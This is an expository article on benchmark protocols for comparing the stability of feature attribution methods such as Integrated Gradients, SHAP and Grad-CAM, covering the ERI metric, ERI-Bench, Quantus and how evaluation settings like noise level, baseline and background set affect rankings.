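# Benchmark protocols for comparing the stability of explanation methods

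## Attribution methods, stability and the need for a fixed test

Feature attribution methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make complex machine-learning models understandable to people. An attribution method scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a particular prediction of a trained model. A feature may be a column in a table, a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

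An attribution method's scores can change even when nothing of substance has, for instance when a sensor reading is slightly off or someone retrains the model. Researchers therefore compare these methods by how steady their scores are. This comparison needs a benchmark protocol, which is a fixed set of models, data, settings and procedures that everyone uses.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formally defined the attribution problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A model is a function f that takes n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one output. An attribution of f(x), relative to a reference input x′ called the baseline, is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output.

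Suppose a bank's scoring model computes 3 × income + 2 × savings. An applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1, in convenient units, scores 8. Against a baseline applicant with no income or savings, the attribution is the vector (6, 2), meaning that income contributed 6 points and savings 2. Here, "explainer" means an attribution method together with its settings, including the baseline.

A model this simple can be explained without a special method, because each feature's contribution follows directly from the coefficients. In a deep network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others, and attribution methods differ in how they divide the credit for the joint effect among the features.

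### How the common methods compute their scores

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly, so aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the bank's model this gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 1 = 2, the same answer as before.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input instead of taking it at the input alone:

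aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If features are added to the prediction one at a time in random order, a feature's score is the average change in the output when it is added. An exact calculation for d features needs 2ᵈ evaluations, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, so most versions sample the orderings or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

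Permutation importance, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work, shuffles one feature's values across the rows of a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. A large increase means the model relied on that feature. The score describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset, whereas the other methods here explain one prediction at a time.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for explaining convolutional image classifiers using the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse maps of the image. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap scores regions rather than individual pixels, and software stretches it to the size of the image.

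Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all return (6, 2) on the bank's linear model with a zero baseline. On real models, the methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the explanations rank the features identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

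### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little an attribution changes in response to a change that should not affect it. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model uses. Both terms have many competing formal definitions. Yeh and colleagues provide a pair that clearly shows the difference, and Sarpong and Commey describe this pair as standard.

Yeh and colleagues measure stability with max-sensitivity, the largest distance between the attribution at x and the attribution at any other input within a radius r of x. Their measure of faithfulness, infidelity, also uses the model's output. For each perturbation I subtracted from the input, it compares the change in output that the attribution a implies, I · a, with the actual change, f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many perturbations. Max-sensitivity is calculated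 without f(x), so an explainer can get a perfect score on it and still be wrong.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0. Any noise smaller than 1 leaves x on the flat stretch, where the score is still exactly 0, so the attribution is perfectly stable under such noise. Yet moving x, the only feature, from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so with I = 2 the attribution implies a change of 0 when the true change is 1. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives the feature a score of 1.

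Image models provide a less artificial example. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. According to the survey by Sarpong and Commey, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of standard image classifiers with random values and found that guided backpropagation's heatmaps looked much the same as before. Randomising the weights destroys whatever the model had learned, so the attribution ought to change, and an explainer whose output stays constant is at fault. The definition of stability therefore needs the clause "that should not alter it", which excludes changes like this one.

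An attribution can also be faithful and unstable. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical diagnostic model with two features, cholesterol level and sodium intake. Two patients have similar values on both and receive the same prediction, but the boundary between the model's two diagnoses is jagged near them, and the gradient gives each patient a different top feature. The gradient can be correct for both patients, because the model's output slopes in different directions at the two points. With a smoother boundary, the explanations agree. A poor stability score can therefore come from the explainer or from the model it explains, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

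Making an attribution more stable does not have to make it less faithful. Yeh and colleagues showed that averaging an attribution over a neighbourhood lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. In their experiments, averaging often improved both.

### Testing without a ground truth

For most models, we can't evaluate an attribution by comparing it with the correct one, because no correct one is available. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that writing it down would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the attribution was supposed to provide.

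Complete knowledge of the function would not always help either. Take a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with x = (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), so that the output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to the first feature, which is the smaller one at every point along the path after the baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, since changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example and proposed Integrated Gradients, conceded that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Attributions from a single method can also differ with the baseline. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0).

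Researchers have tried indirect checks. One scrambles the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction falls. However, the prediction may fall only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data. Another check measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. A truthful attribution can score badly on this check when the model legitimately relies on the surroundings, for example when it recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf underneath. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method.

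There are exceptions. Bastings and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey discuss, planted shortcut words in the training data of text classifiers, confirmed that the models relied on them, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top. This provides a known correct answer to compare attributions against, but only for models prepared for the purpose.

Testing how attributions behave under controlled changes does not require knowing the right attribution for an input. The tester only needs to know that two attributions should be nearly the same. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) require of every explanation method that a small perturbation of the input should not change the attribution significantly if it leaves the network's decision unchanged.

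*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) and the benchmark ERI-Bench, extends the requirement to four kinds of change. Input noise is a small random disturbance of the feature values, such as measurement error. Redundant features carry the same information, as when a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. This duplication should not affect whether temperature counts as important. Model updates replace the model with a later training checkpoint or a retrained copy whose predictions barely differ. Data shift is a mild change in the inputs the model receives, over time or between sources.

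The assumption that attributions should stay the same is hard to dispute when a temperature column is duplicated, at least if the two columns are counted as one quantity. It is weaker when a model is retrained, because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A faithful explainer should then return different attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude agreement between separately trained models from their definition of consistency for this reason.

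### How fragmented the measurement is

*Unifying VXAI* (VXAI stands for the evaluation of explainable AI) is a systematic review of metrics for evaluating explanations without human subjects. Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They merged the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups, each made up of metrics that measure roughly the same thing. The median group draws on five publications, and eight groups draw on only one.

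Faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, gets the most attention, with 18 groups aimed at it directly and three more in part. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with annotated or synthetic ground truth. Its popularity is a little surprising, since ground truth seldom exists. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that when people supply the annotations, the comparison tends to measure whether an explanation looks plausible to humans.

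Researchers also use conflicting terms for stability. Dembinsky and colleagues put most of it under "continuity", meaning that similar cases should receive similar explanations. They reserve "consistency" for an explainer that returns the same result when run twice on the same case. Others call continuity "stability" or "robustness". Nauta and colleagues also use "consistency" for agreement between different models trained on the same data. Two papers may therefore both report a consistency score but measure different properties.

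Many of the 400-odd metrics turned out to be closely related. Some differ only in their hyperparameters (the numerical settings of the test), evaluation set-up or dataset-specific details. These differences matter even when the formula is identical. If one team adds faint noise to sensor readings and another adds strong noise to photographs, their two stability figures for Integrated Gradients can't show whose explainer is more stable. Loose settings also leave room for abuse. In the position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn that researchers can adjust evaluation parameters until a favoured method comes out ahead.

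Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the field lacks standardised evaluation protocols and a consensus on which metrics to use when. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so for now they advise practitioners to apply several and compare the results with those of naive or random explanations. They ran no experiments to see where the metrics agree or conflict, and they leave that work and a standard benchmarking suite to future research.

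## The difference between a benchmark protocol and a reliability metric

A benchmark protocol specifies which explainers, models and data to use and what change to apply. A researcher following it records the attributions before and after the change. The reliability metric is the formula that turns those attributions into a stability score.

### The drift formula

Sengupta and colleagues write E(x) for the attribution that an explainer returns for the input x. They draw a transformation τ, such as added noise, at random from a distribution Ω, which sets how likely each possible change is. Drift is the average distance d between the attributions before and after the transformation:

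Δ(x) = average over τ ∼ Ω of d(E(x), E(τ(x)))

The Explanation Reliability Index converts drift into a score between 0 and 1:

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

The score is 1 when the attribution does not change and 0.5 when the drift is 1, and it approaches 0 as the drift grows. The notation best suits changes to the input. When the transformation replaces the model, x stays the same and E changes, because the explainer is now applied to a different model.

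The protocol supplies some of these symbols and the metric supplies the rest:

| Symbol | Meaning | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| x | The inputs to explain | Protocol |
| E | The explainer with its settings, applied to a particular trained model | Protocol |
| τ and Ω | The possible changes and how likely each one is | Protocol |
| d | The distance between two attributions | Metric |
| Average | The way of combining many distances into one drift value | Metric |
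| 1/(1 + Δ) | The conversion of drift into a score | Metric |

The conversion from drift to score is a convention. Sengupta and colleagues require only that the score fall as drift rises and approach 1 as drift approaches 0. The function e^(−Δ) would also meet these conditions, and one theorem in their appendix uses 1 − Δ. All three functions rank explainers in the same order for a given input, but a drift of 0.5 becomes a score of 0.67, 0.61 or 0.50 depending on the function.

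### The components of ERI and the role of ERI-Bench

ERI has five components, each for a different kind of change:

- ERI-S: small random noise in the input.
- ERI-R: a feature that nearly duplicates another, before and after merging the two.
- ERI-M: successive training checkpoints, or copies of the model trained from different random seeds.
- ERI-D: two slightly different data distributions.
- ERI-T: consecutive steps of a time series.

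ERI-D differs slightly from the general formula. The formula averages many distances, but ERI-D takes the distance between two average attributions, so individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

These definitions don't specify the dataset, the noise strength or the checkpoints to compare. ERI-Bench is meant to settle these choices. Sengupta and colleagues define it as a "standardized benchmark protocol" that specifies datasets, controlled transformations and evaluation procedures. The transformations comprise input perturbations, constructions for redundant features, checkpoint schedules, and shifts over time or between data distributions. They write that ERI-Bench is "not itself a reliability metric" and describe it as the experimental scaffolding for computing ERI consistently. They also require each component to vary one factor while everything else stays fixed, so a low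 ERI-S score can't be the result of a retrained model.

### The same metric under two protocols

For the model f(x) = x², an explainer that returns the gradient gives 2x, so noise of size δ moves the attribution by 2δ. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average size of δ is about 0.8σ, so the average drift is about 1.6σ. With the same model, explainer and metric, σ = 0.1 gives a drift of 0.16 and an ERI-S of 0.86, while σ = 0.2 gives a drift of 0.32 and an ERI-S of 0.76. Sengupta and colleagues derive the general result that, for small noise, the drift of a smooth explainer grows roughly in proportion to σ.

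Suppose another team tests a different explainer on this model with σ = 0.2 and reports a score of 0.80. Despite its lower score, their explainer is more stable than the one with the published score of 0.86, which was measured at σ = 0.1. A score of 0.80 means a drift of 0.25, which would be about 0.125 at σ = 0.1, for a score of 0.89.

Doubling the noise can also change the result when both explainers go through the same test. The earlier function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is flat above x = 1. At x = 2, gradient times input returns 0 and Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, returns 1. If the noise is +0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, x stays on the flat stretch, so neither attribution changes and both explainers score 1. If the noise is +1.2 or −1.2, half the draws lower x to 0.8, where both explainers return 0.8, a change of 0.2 for Integrated Gradients and 0.8 for gradient times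 input. Averaged over all draws, the drifts are 0.1 and 0.4, so Integrated Gradients scores 0.91 and gradient times input 0.71, whereas they tied under the smaller noise.

The explainer is also part of the protocol, and changing it can change which model scores as most stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three neural networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. Their main metric was overlap, the area that both heatmaps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. With LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 scored 0.777 and DenseNet201 scored 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, another related method, DenseNet201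 scored 0.690 and InceptionV3 scored 0.643. ResNet50V2 scored lowest with both methods. Elangovan and Ting warn that a developer could publish InceptionV3's 0.777 and leave out its 0.643.

### Several metrics under the same protocol

The same recorded attributions can also support opposite conclusions, depending on the metric. Suppose a protocol perturbs an input five times. Explainer A's attribution moves by 0.2 each time, while explainer B's doesn't move four times and moves by 0.8 once. B has the lower average drift, 0.16 against 0.20, so it has the higher ERI. Max-sensitivity is the largest distance, so A does better on it, with 0.2 against 0.8. Someone who only needs explanations to be steady on average might prefer B, but a doctor who acts on each explanation individually has reason to prefer A.

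This happens with real data as well. Elangovan and Ting also scored their heatmaps by correlation, which compares the intensity of every pixel instead of the outline of the highlighted area. With LayerCAM, the order from most to least stable was InceptionV3, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 by overlap and the reverse by correlation. The two metrics also gave opposite orders with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting base their argument on overlap, but in their figures the choice of metric matters at least as much as the choice of explainer.

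### Libraries of metrics

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library for evaluating explanations. The library now offers more than 35 metrics in six categories. Eight of them, including max-sensitivity, fall under robustness, the library's term for stability.

According to Quantus' *Getting Started* guide, the user provides a model, a batch of inputs with labels, and either precomputed attributions or a function that computes them. Robustness metrics need the function because the library must recompute attributions for perturbed inputs. The user can also set the type of noise, the number of perturbed samples, the distance function and the normalisation, or replace any of these with their own code. The guide's example for max-sensitivity uses uniform noise and 10 samples.

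Two papers could therefore both report max-sensitivity "computed with Quantus" and share only the formula. By default, the library prints a warning about influential settings whenever a user sets up a metric, and Quantus' *User guidelines* advise adapting the settings to the task and data. That is sensible for a general-purpose library, since noise that barely shows in a photograph might obscure the signal in a brain recording. But it means the library standardises only the calculation, and users must choose the protocol themselves.

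In the guidelines, the developers caution that their versions of published metrics may differ from the originals, because most of the original authors had not released their code and some had omitted the hyperparameters or even the mathematical definition.

### Choosing settings to change a ranking

Seth and Sankarapu based their warning about adjusted evaluation settings on an experiment in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024). The experiment compared three explainers: saliency, which scores each pixel by its gradient; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time; and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that relies on sampling.

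Wickstrøm and colleagues used a common version of the pixel-scrambling test of faithfulness, which replaces pixels from the highest attribution score down. The result is the area under the curve of the model's output, which is smaller when the output falls quickly, so lower is better. The tester has to choose how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with and whether to normalise the attributions. Using options already common in the literature, Wickstrøm and colleagues searched 18 combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen explainer over its rivals.

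On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, LRP had the worst score (25.19) and Saliency the best (20.23) when uniform noise replaced the pixels. When blurring replaced them, LRP had the best score, 19.31 against 22.96 for Saliency. On a set of small chest X-rays, any of the three explainers could win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
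| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The results could be manipulated less on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from which the experiment used 100 images. Saliency came first whichever explainer the settings favoured, although the settings chosen for Kernel SHAP cut Saliency's lead over Kernel SHAP from 3% to under 1%.

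As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed ranking the explainers under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Across their four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, on a scale where lower is better. The standard deviations reached 0.31, so the averages hardly separate the explainers. Someone still has to choose the settings, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad selection could make manipulation easier.

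They tested only faithfulness metrics and left stability metrics to future work. Stability tests also have free settings, including the type and size of the noise, so a similar search should be possible for them.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) later found the same sensitivity in a larger set of explainers. It applied Deletion, a version of the pixel-replacement test for faithfulness, to more than 15 explainers and over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. The paper also proves that the best explainer can depend on the replacement even for a linear model. The bank's scoring model, 3 × income + 2 × savings, shows why. For an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 4, setting income to zero changes the score by 6 and setting savings to zero changes it by 8, so savings matter more. If the same amount of noise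 is added to either feature instead, the score changes by 3 per unit for income and 2 per unit for savings, so income matters more. Replacing values with zero therefore favors gradient times input, while adding noise favors the plain gradient.

A ranking can be stable across different settings and still be wrong. Picard and colleagues got a more stable ranking from Insertion, a test that starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. They don't consider it more trustworthy, because explainers get 80% of their Insertion score on images that look very unlike the training data.

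Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, changed a setting inside the metric. The study compared seven explainers on 500 images of skin lesions by converting each heatmap into a highlighted area and measuring its overlap with the lesion's true outline. A cutoff determines how high a pixel must score to count as highlighted. At a cutoff of 0.3, the explainer XRAI came first with 0.278 and LIME came fourth with 0.157. At 0.7, LIME was narrowly ahead, by 0.157 to 0.148. Aksoy recommends combining the results from 19 cutoffs. Elangovan and Ting's overlap scores also depend on a cutoff, which they set at 0.2.

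### Where to draw the line

One could object that the distinction between protocol and metric is blurred, because choosing a transformation already means deciding what should stay the same. A test that adds noise and penalises any change in the attribution is based on the assumption that a good attribution would survive that noise, which looks like part of the definition of reliability. In the example with the flat function, noise of −1.2 lowered the model's output from 1 to 0.8, so there was good reason for the Integrated Gradients attribution to change, but the method's score still fell.

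Existing work doesn't distinguish protocols from metrics consistently either. Sengupta and colleagues use the transformation to tell the ERI components apart, which makes it part of the metric. But their appendix lists the choice of distance, which is central to any metric, among the things that ERI-Bench standardises. In Quantus, the type of noise is a setting of the metric, and according to its documentation each configuration is a separate metric, so max-sensitivity with 10 samples and max-sensitivity with 20 samples are two metrics.

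A workable way to separate the protocol from the metric is to check whether a change requires running the explainers again. A new noise level does, so noise belongs to the protocol. Aksoy's cutoff belongs to the metric, because anyone can apply a new cutoff or distance to saved attributions without access to the model. The objection still holds in that a protocol contains a judgement about what should stay the same, which its designers need to defend.

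For reproducibility, declaring a setting matters more than classifying it as part of the protocol or the metric. Nobody can reproduce an ERI-S score without knowing the noise level, for example. Elangovan and Ting compare a claim of stability that doesn't name the explainer to a claim of statistical significance that doesn't name the test. The comparison also applies to stability claims that leave out the transformation or the distance.

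Researchers could declare every setting truthfully and still manipulate a ranking by choosing convenient ones, since the options that Wickstrøm and colleagues searched were all in common use. A shared protocol offers some protection, because its designers fix the settings before other teams submit their explainers. The protection is weaker when the designers include their own explainer in the comparison, as Sengupta and colleagues do with MCIR, a method from their earlier work.

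## Models, data and explainer settings that must be held constant

A stability test measures the effect of a transformation by the difference between two attributions. This works only if nothing else changes between the two runs, so a protocol has to fix the model, the data and the explainer's settings before applying the transformation.

### The model, the data and the output

To hold the model constant, researchers save its trained weights and load the same file for every run. Describing the architecture and training procedure isn't enough, because retraining the network from a different random start produces different weights. The network must also run in inference mode. Many networks use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and if it stays on, attributions vary from run to run even with identical weights.

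The data split determines which rows train the model and which test it. Most pipelines also standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and both values should come from the same training rows in every run.

The protocol also needs to list the exact test inputs. A small sample can be enough to rank features over a whole dataset. *φ-Table* (2025) compared SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 inputs with a ranking from up to 600 and found them stable even at the small sizes. But a stable ranking over a dataset is little evidence that explanations are stable for single inputs, such as the two patients near a jagged decision boundary in Hill and colleagues' example.

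An explainer can explain either a classifier's raw class scores or the probabilities computed from them. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. If the raw score is a linear function of the features, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the gradient explainer has no drift under input noise and an ERI-S of 1. The gradient of the probability falls from 0.25 times the raw score's gradient at p = 0.5 to 0.09 times at p = 0.9, so the same noise causes drift.

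The protocol must also specify which class to explain. If noise changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog" and the explainer always explains the predicted class, the test compares an explanation of "cat" with an explanation of "dog". Choosing the class on the original input and keeping it for the noisy inputs avoids this.

### Baselines and steps for Integrated Gradients

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the bank's model, 3 × income + 2 × savings, gave the applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1 the attribution (6, 2). If the baseline is instead the average applicant, with an income of 2 and savings of 0.5, the attribution is (0, 1), and income goes from the most important feature to an irrelevant one. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why the applicant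 scores 8 rather than 0, and the second explains why she scores 8 rather than 7.

If the baseline changed in this way between two runs, the distance between the attributions would be about 6.1 and the ERI score would be 0.14, even though the model and the applicant were the same. This could easily happen by accident, because a baseline of zero means no income or savings in the raw data but means the average applicant once the data are standardised.

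A baseline can affect the stability score even when it is held constant. Noise in the bank's inputs moves the attribution by the same amount whatever the baseline, but Sengupta and colleagues list division by the attribution's length as the normalisation for ERI-S. The length is 6.3 for (6, 2) and 1 for (0, 1), so the same noise counts 6.3 times as much when the baseline is the average applicant, which gives (0, 1).

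Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs and one ResNet-18 classifier. They compared Integrated Gradients with two variants that take a different path from the baseline to the image. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and their own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, adds the broad structure of the image before the fine detail. The score is DiffID, the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, and higher is better:

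| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each baseline produces a different ranking of the explainers. Plain Integrated Gradients moves from last place to second when the baseline changes from the zero image to the blurred copy, because its score nearly doubles. Kim and colleagues use the zero image by default, and their own method has its largest lead with that baseline. DiffID measures faithfulness, so the table doesn't show how much the baseline would change a ranking by stability.

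The number of steps controls how accurately a program approximates the integral. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the exact attribution is 1. A program that takes the gradient at the start of each of N equal steps gets 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 with 10 steps and 0.995 with 200. An inaccurate approximation breaks completeness, so completeness can be used as a check. In the text experiments in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), results levelled off at about 300 steps. The approximation error can differ between an input and its noisy copy, so too few steps can add to the measured drift.

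### The background set for SHAP

When SHAP leaves a feature out, the model still needs a value for it. SHAP fills in values from a background set, usually a sample of training rows, and averages the model's outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background set changes the quantity SHAP approximates.

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how explanations depend on the data, using a model that returns 1 if its two inputs have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The paper studies partial dependence, the model's average output when one feature is fixed and the others vary as in the data. SHAP computes the same average over its background set when only that feature is present. If the first input is fixed at 1, the average equals the share of positive values in the second input. That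 share is 0.5 if the second input is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and 0.75 if the range is −1 to 3.

Baniecki and colleagues also prove a limit on such changes. If every prediction lies between -B and B, the average changes by at most 2B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For a model that outputs probabilities, a distance of 0.1 can therefore change the average by at most 0.2.

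Even background rows drawn at random from the same data give different SHAP values from one draw to the next. In the bank's model, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. If incomes have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.1, which gives every applicant's income score a standard error of 0.3 points.

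Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested how background data size affects explanations of a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random background sets of each size and used each set to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 patients. When the background sets grew from 100 rows to 1,000, the total variance of the scores fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 27 to 5 for heart rate.

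Using more rows made feature rankings more stable, but the size of the effect depended on how strictly Yuan and colleagues compared them. When they split each ranking into quarters and checked whether the same features landed in the same quarter, agreement was already 0.87 with 100 rows and rose to 0.92 with 1,000. Agreement on the order of neighbouring features rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important features kept their places better than those in the middle. The study covers one dataset and one model, but 100 rows is a common choice and was what SHAP's documentation suggested at the time.

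*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) quotes an observation by Laberge and colleagues that two explainers in the SHAP library randomly select 100 rows whenever the background set is larger. Researchers who report "the training set" as their background may therefore have unknowingly used only 100 rows of it.

How replacement values are drawn also matters. Marginal sampling ignores the values of the features already present, while conditional sampling picks values that plausibly occur with them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) switched from marginal to conditional sampling for its own attribution method and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. τ was between 0.80 and 0.82 on a dataset of insurance costs, but between 0.47 and 0.58 on California house prices, where roughly a quarter of feature pairs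 reversed order. Strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude moved most. The paper recommends reporting both versions in such cases, because marginal sampling describes how the model responds to a change in a feature and conditional sampling describes effects within the data.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference as long as their distributions match, and that the danger comes from skewed or manipulated backgrounds. This is compatible with the intensive care results, where the differences came from small random samples and shrank as the samples grew.

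### Shuffles, random seeds and layers

Permutation importance scores vary with the random shuffle. If a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across shuffles, two runs with different shuffles will differ by about 0.11 on average, even without a transformation. Averaging each score over 10 shuffles cuts this noise to about a third.

Testers can reuse the same shuffles before and after the transformation, which removes much of the noise. The result then depends on one set of shuffles, so they should repeat the comparison with several random seeds. Hill and colleagues estimate an explainer's own noise by running it repeatedly on the same input and calculating the variance. An explainer without random steps, such as Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, has no such noise.

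Permutation importance also needs adapting before it can explain a single input. Sengupta and colleagues describe a version that scores a feature by the expected increase in the model's error at that input when a random draw replaces the feature's value. The data that supply the draws must then also be held constant.

For Grad-CAM, the main setting is the layer, but image size also matters. Later layers usually produce coarser maps. The standard ResNet-18 reduces an image's height and width 32-fold by the end of its last convolutional block, so a 224 × 224 photograph becomes a 7 × 7 map, while a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image becomes a single value. Stretching that value over the image highlights every pixel equally, and after normalisation the map would be stable under almost any noise. Many researchers use a modified ResNet-18 for small images, which produces a 4 × 4 map instead. "Grad-CAM on a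 ResNet-18" is therefore incomplete without the layer, the image size and the version of the network. Sengupta and colleagues specify in their appendix that Grad-CAM++ explains the raw class score, but they identify the layer only as "some convolutional layer".

### The settings in ERI-Bench

Sengupta and colleagues state the following settings for their experiments:

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
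| Brain recordings (EEG) and smartphone motion data (UCI HAR) | Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with two layers, 128 units wide |
| Norwegian electricity demand | Two-layer LSTM, a network for sequences, with hidden size 64 |
| CIFAR-10 images | ResNet-18 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | Baseline of zero in the normalised data |
| SHAP | DeepSHAP with 100 background samples |
| Permutation importance | 10 shuffles per feature |
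| Repetitions | 10 random seeds |

DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity on a reference input, and DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. All explainers run on the same trained models, so differences between their results can't come from retraining.

These settings make the comparison repeatable, but they don't equalize sampling noise across the explainers. Ten shuffles and 100 background samples leave different amounts of noise, and Integrated Gradients has no sampling noise. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the poor stability of permutation importance over time partly to variance from reshuffling. If they are right, more shuffles would improve its score, and its rank partly reflects the choice of ten shuffles.

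In the test across training checkpoints, the spread over 10 seeds combines variation from the random start of training and from random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* distinguishes variation due to the choice of feature subsets, the background values and the training of the model. Testers can separate the variation due to training from the other two by keeping one trained model and changing only the explainer's seed.

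### Varying one factor at a time

Each ERI component should vary only one factor. This is easy for input noise, because the weights, background set and baseline can all stay the same, but harder when the data shift. Suppose the average income of the bank's applicants rises from 2 to 2.5 while savings stay the same. If SHAP keeps the old background set, the average income attribution rises from 0 to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which gives an ERI-D of 0.40. If the tester draws a new background set from the new applicants, the average attribution stays at 0 and ERI-D is 1.

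Under the one-factor rule, the old background set should stay, since it is part of the explainer. Many teams would update it in practice and might reasonably want to know how stable their explanations are when they do, but a protocol should label this as a test of two changes together. The same problem arises when a team retrains a model on new data and takes the background set from the new training rows.

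Varying one factor shows its effect only at the chosen values of the others. In the earlier example of the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), noise that raises x₂ by δ moves the Integrated Gradients attribution by (δ/2, δ/2), a distance of 0.71δ, when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), the same noise moves the attribution by (0, δ), a distance of δ. A test with a single baseline would not show that the effect of the noise depends on the baseline.

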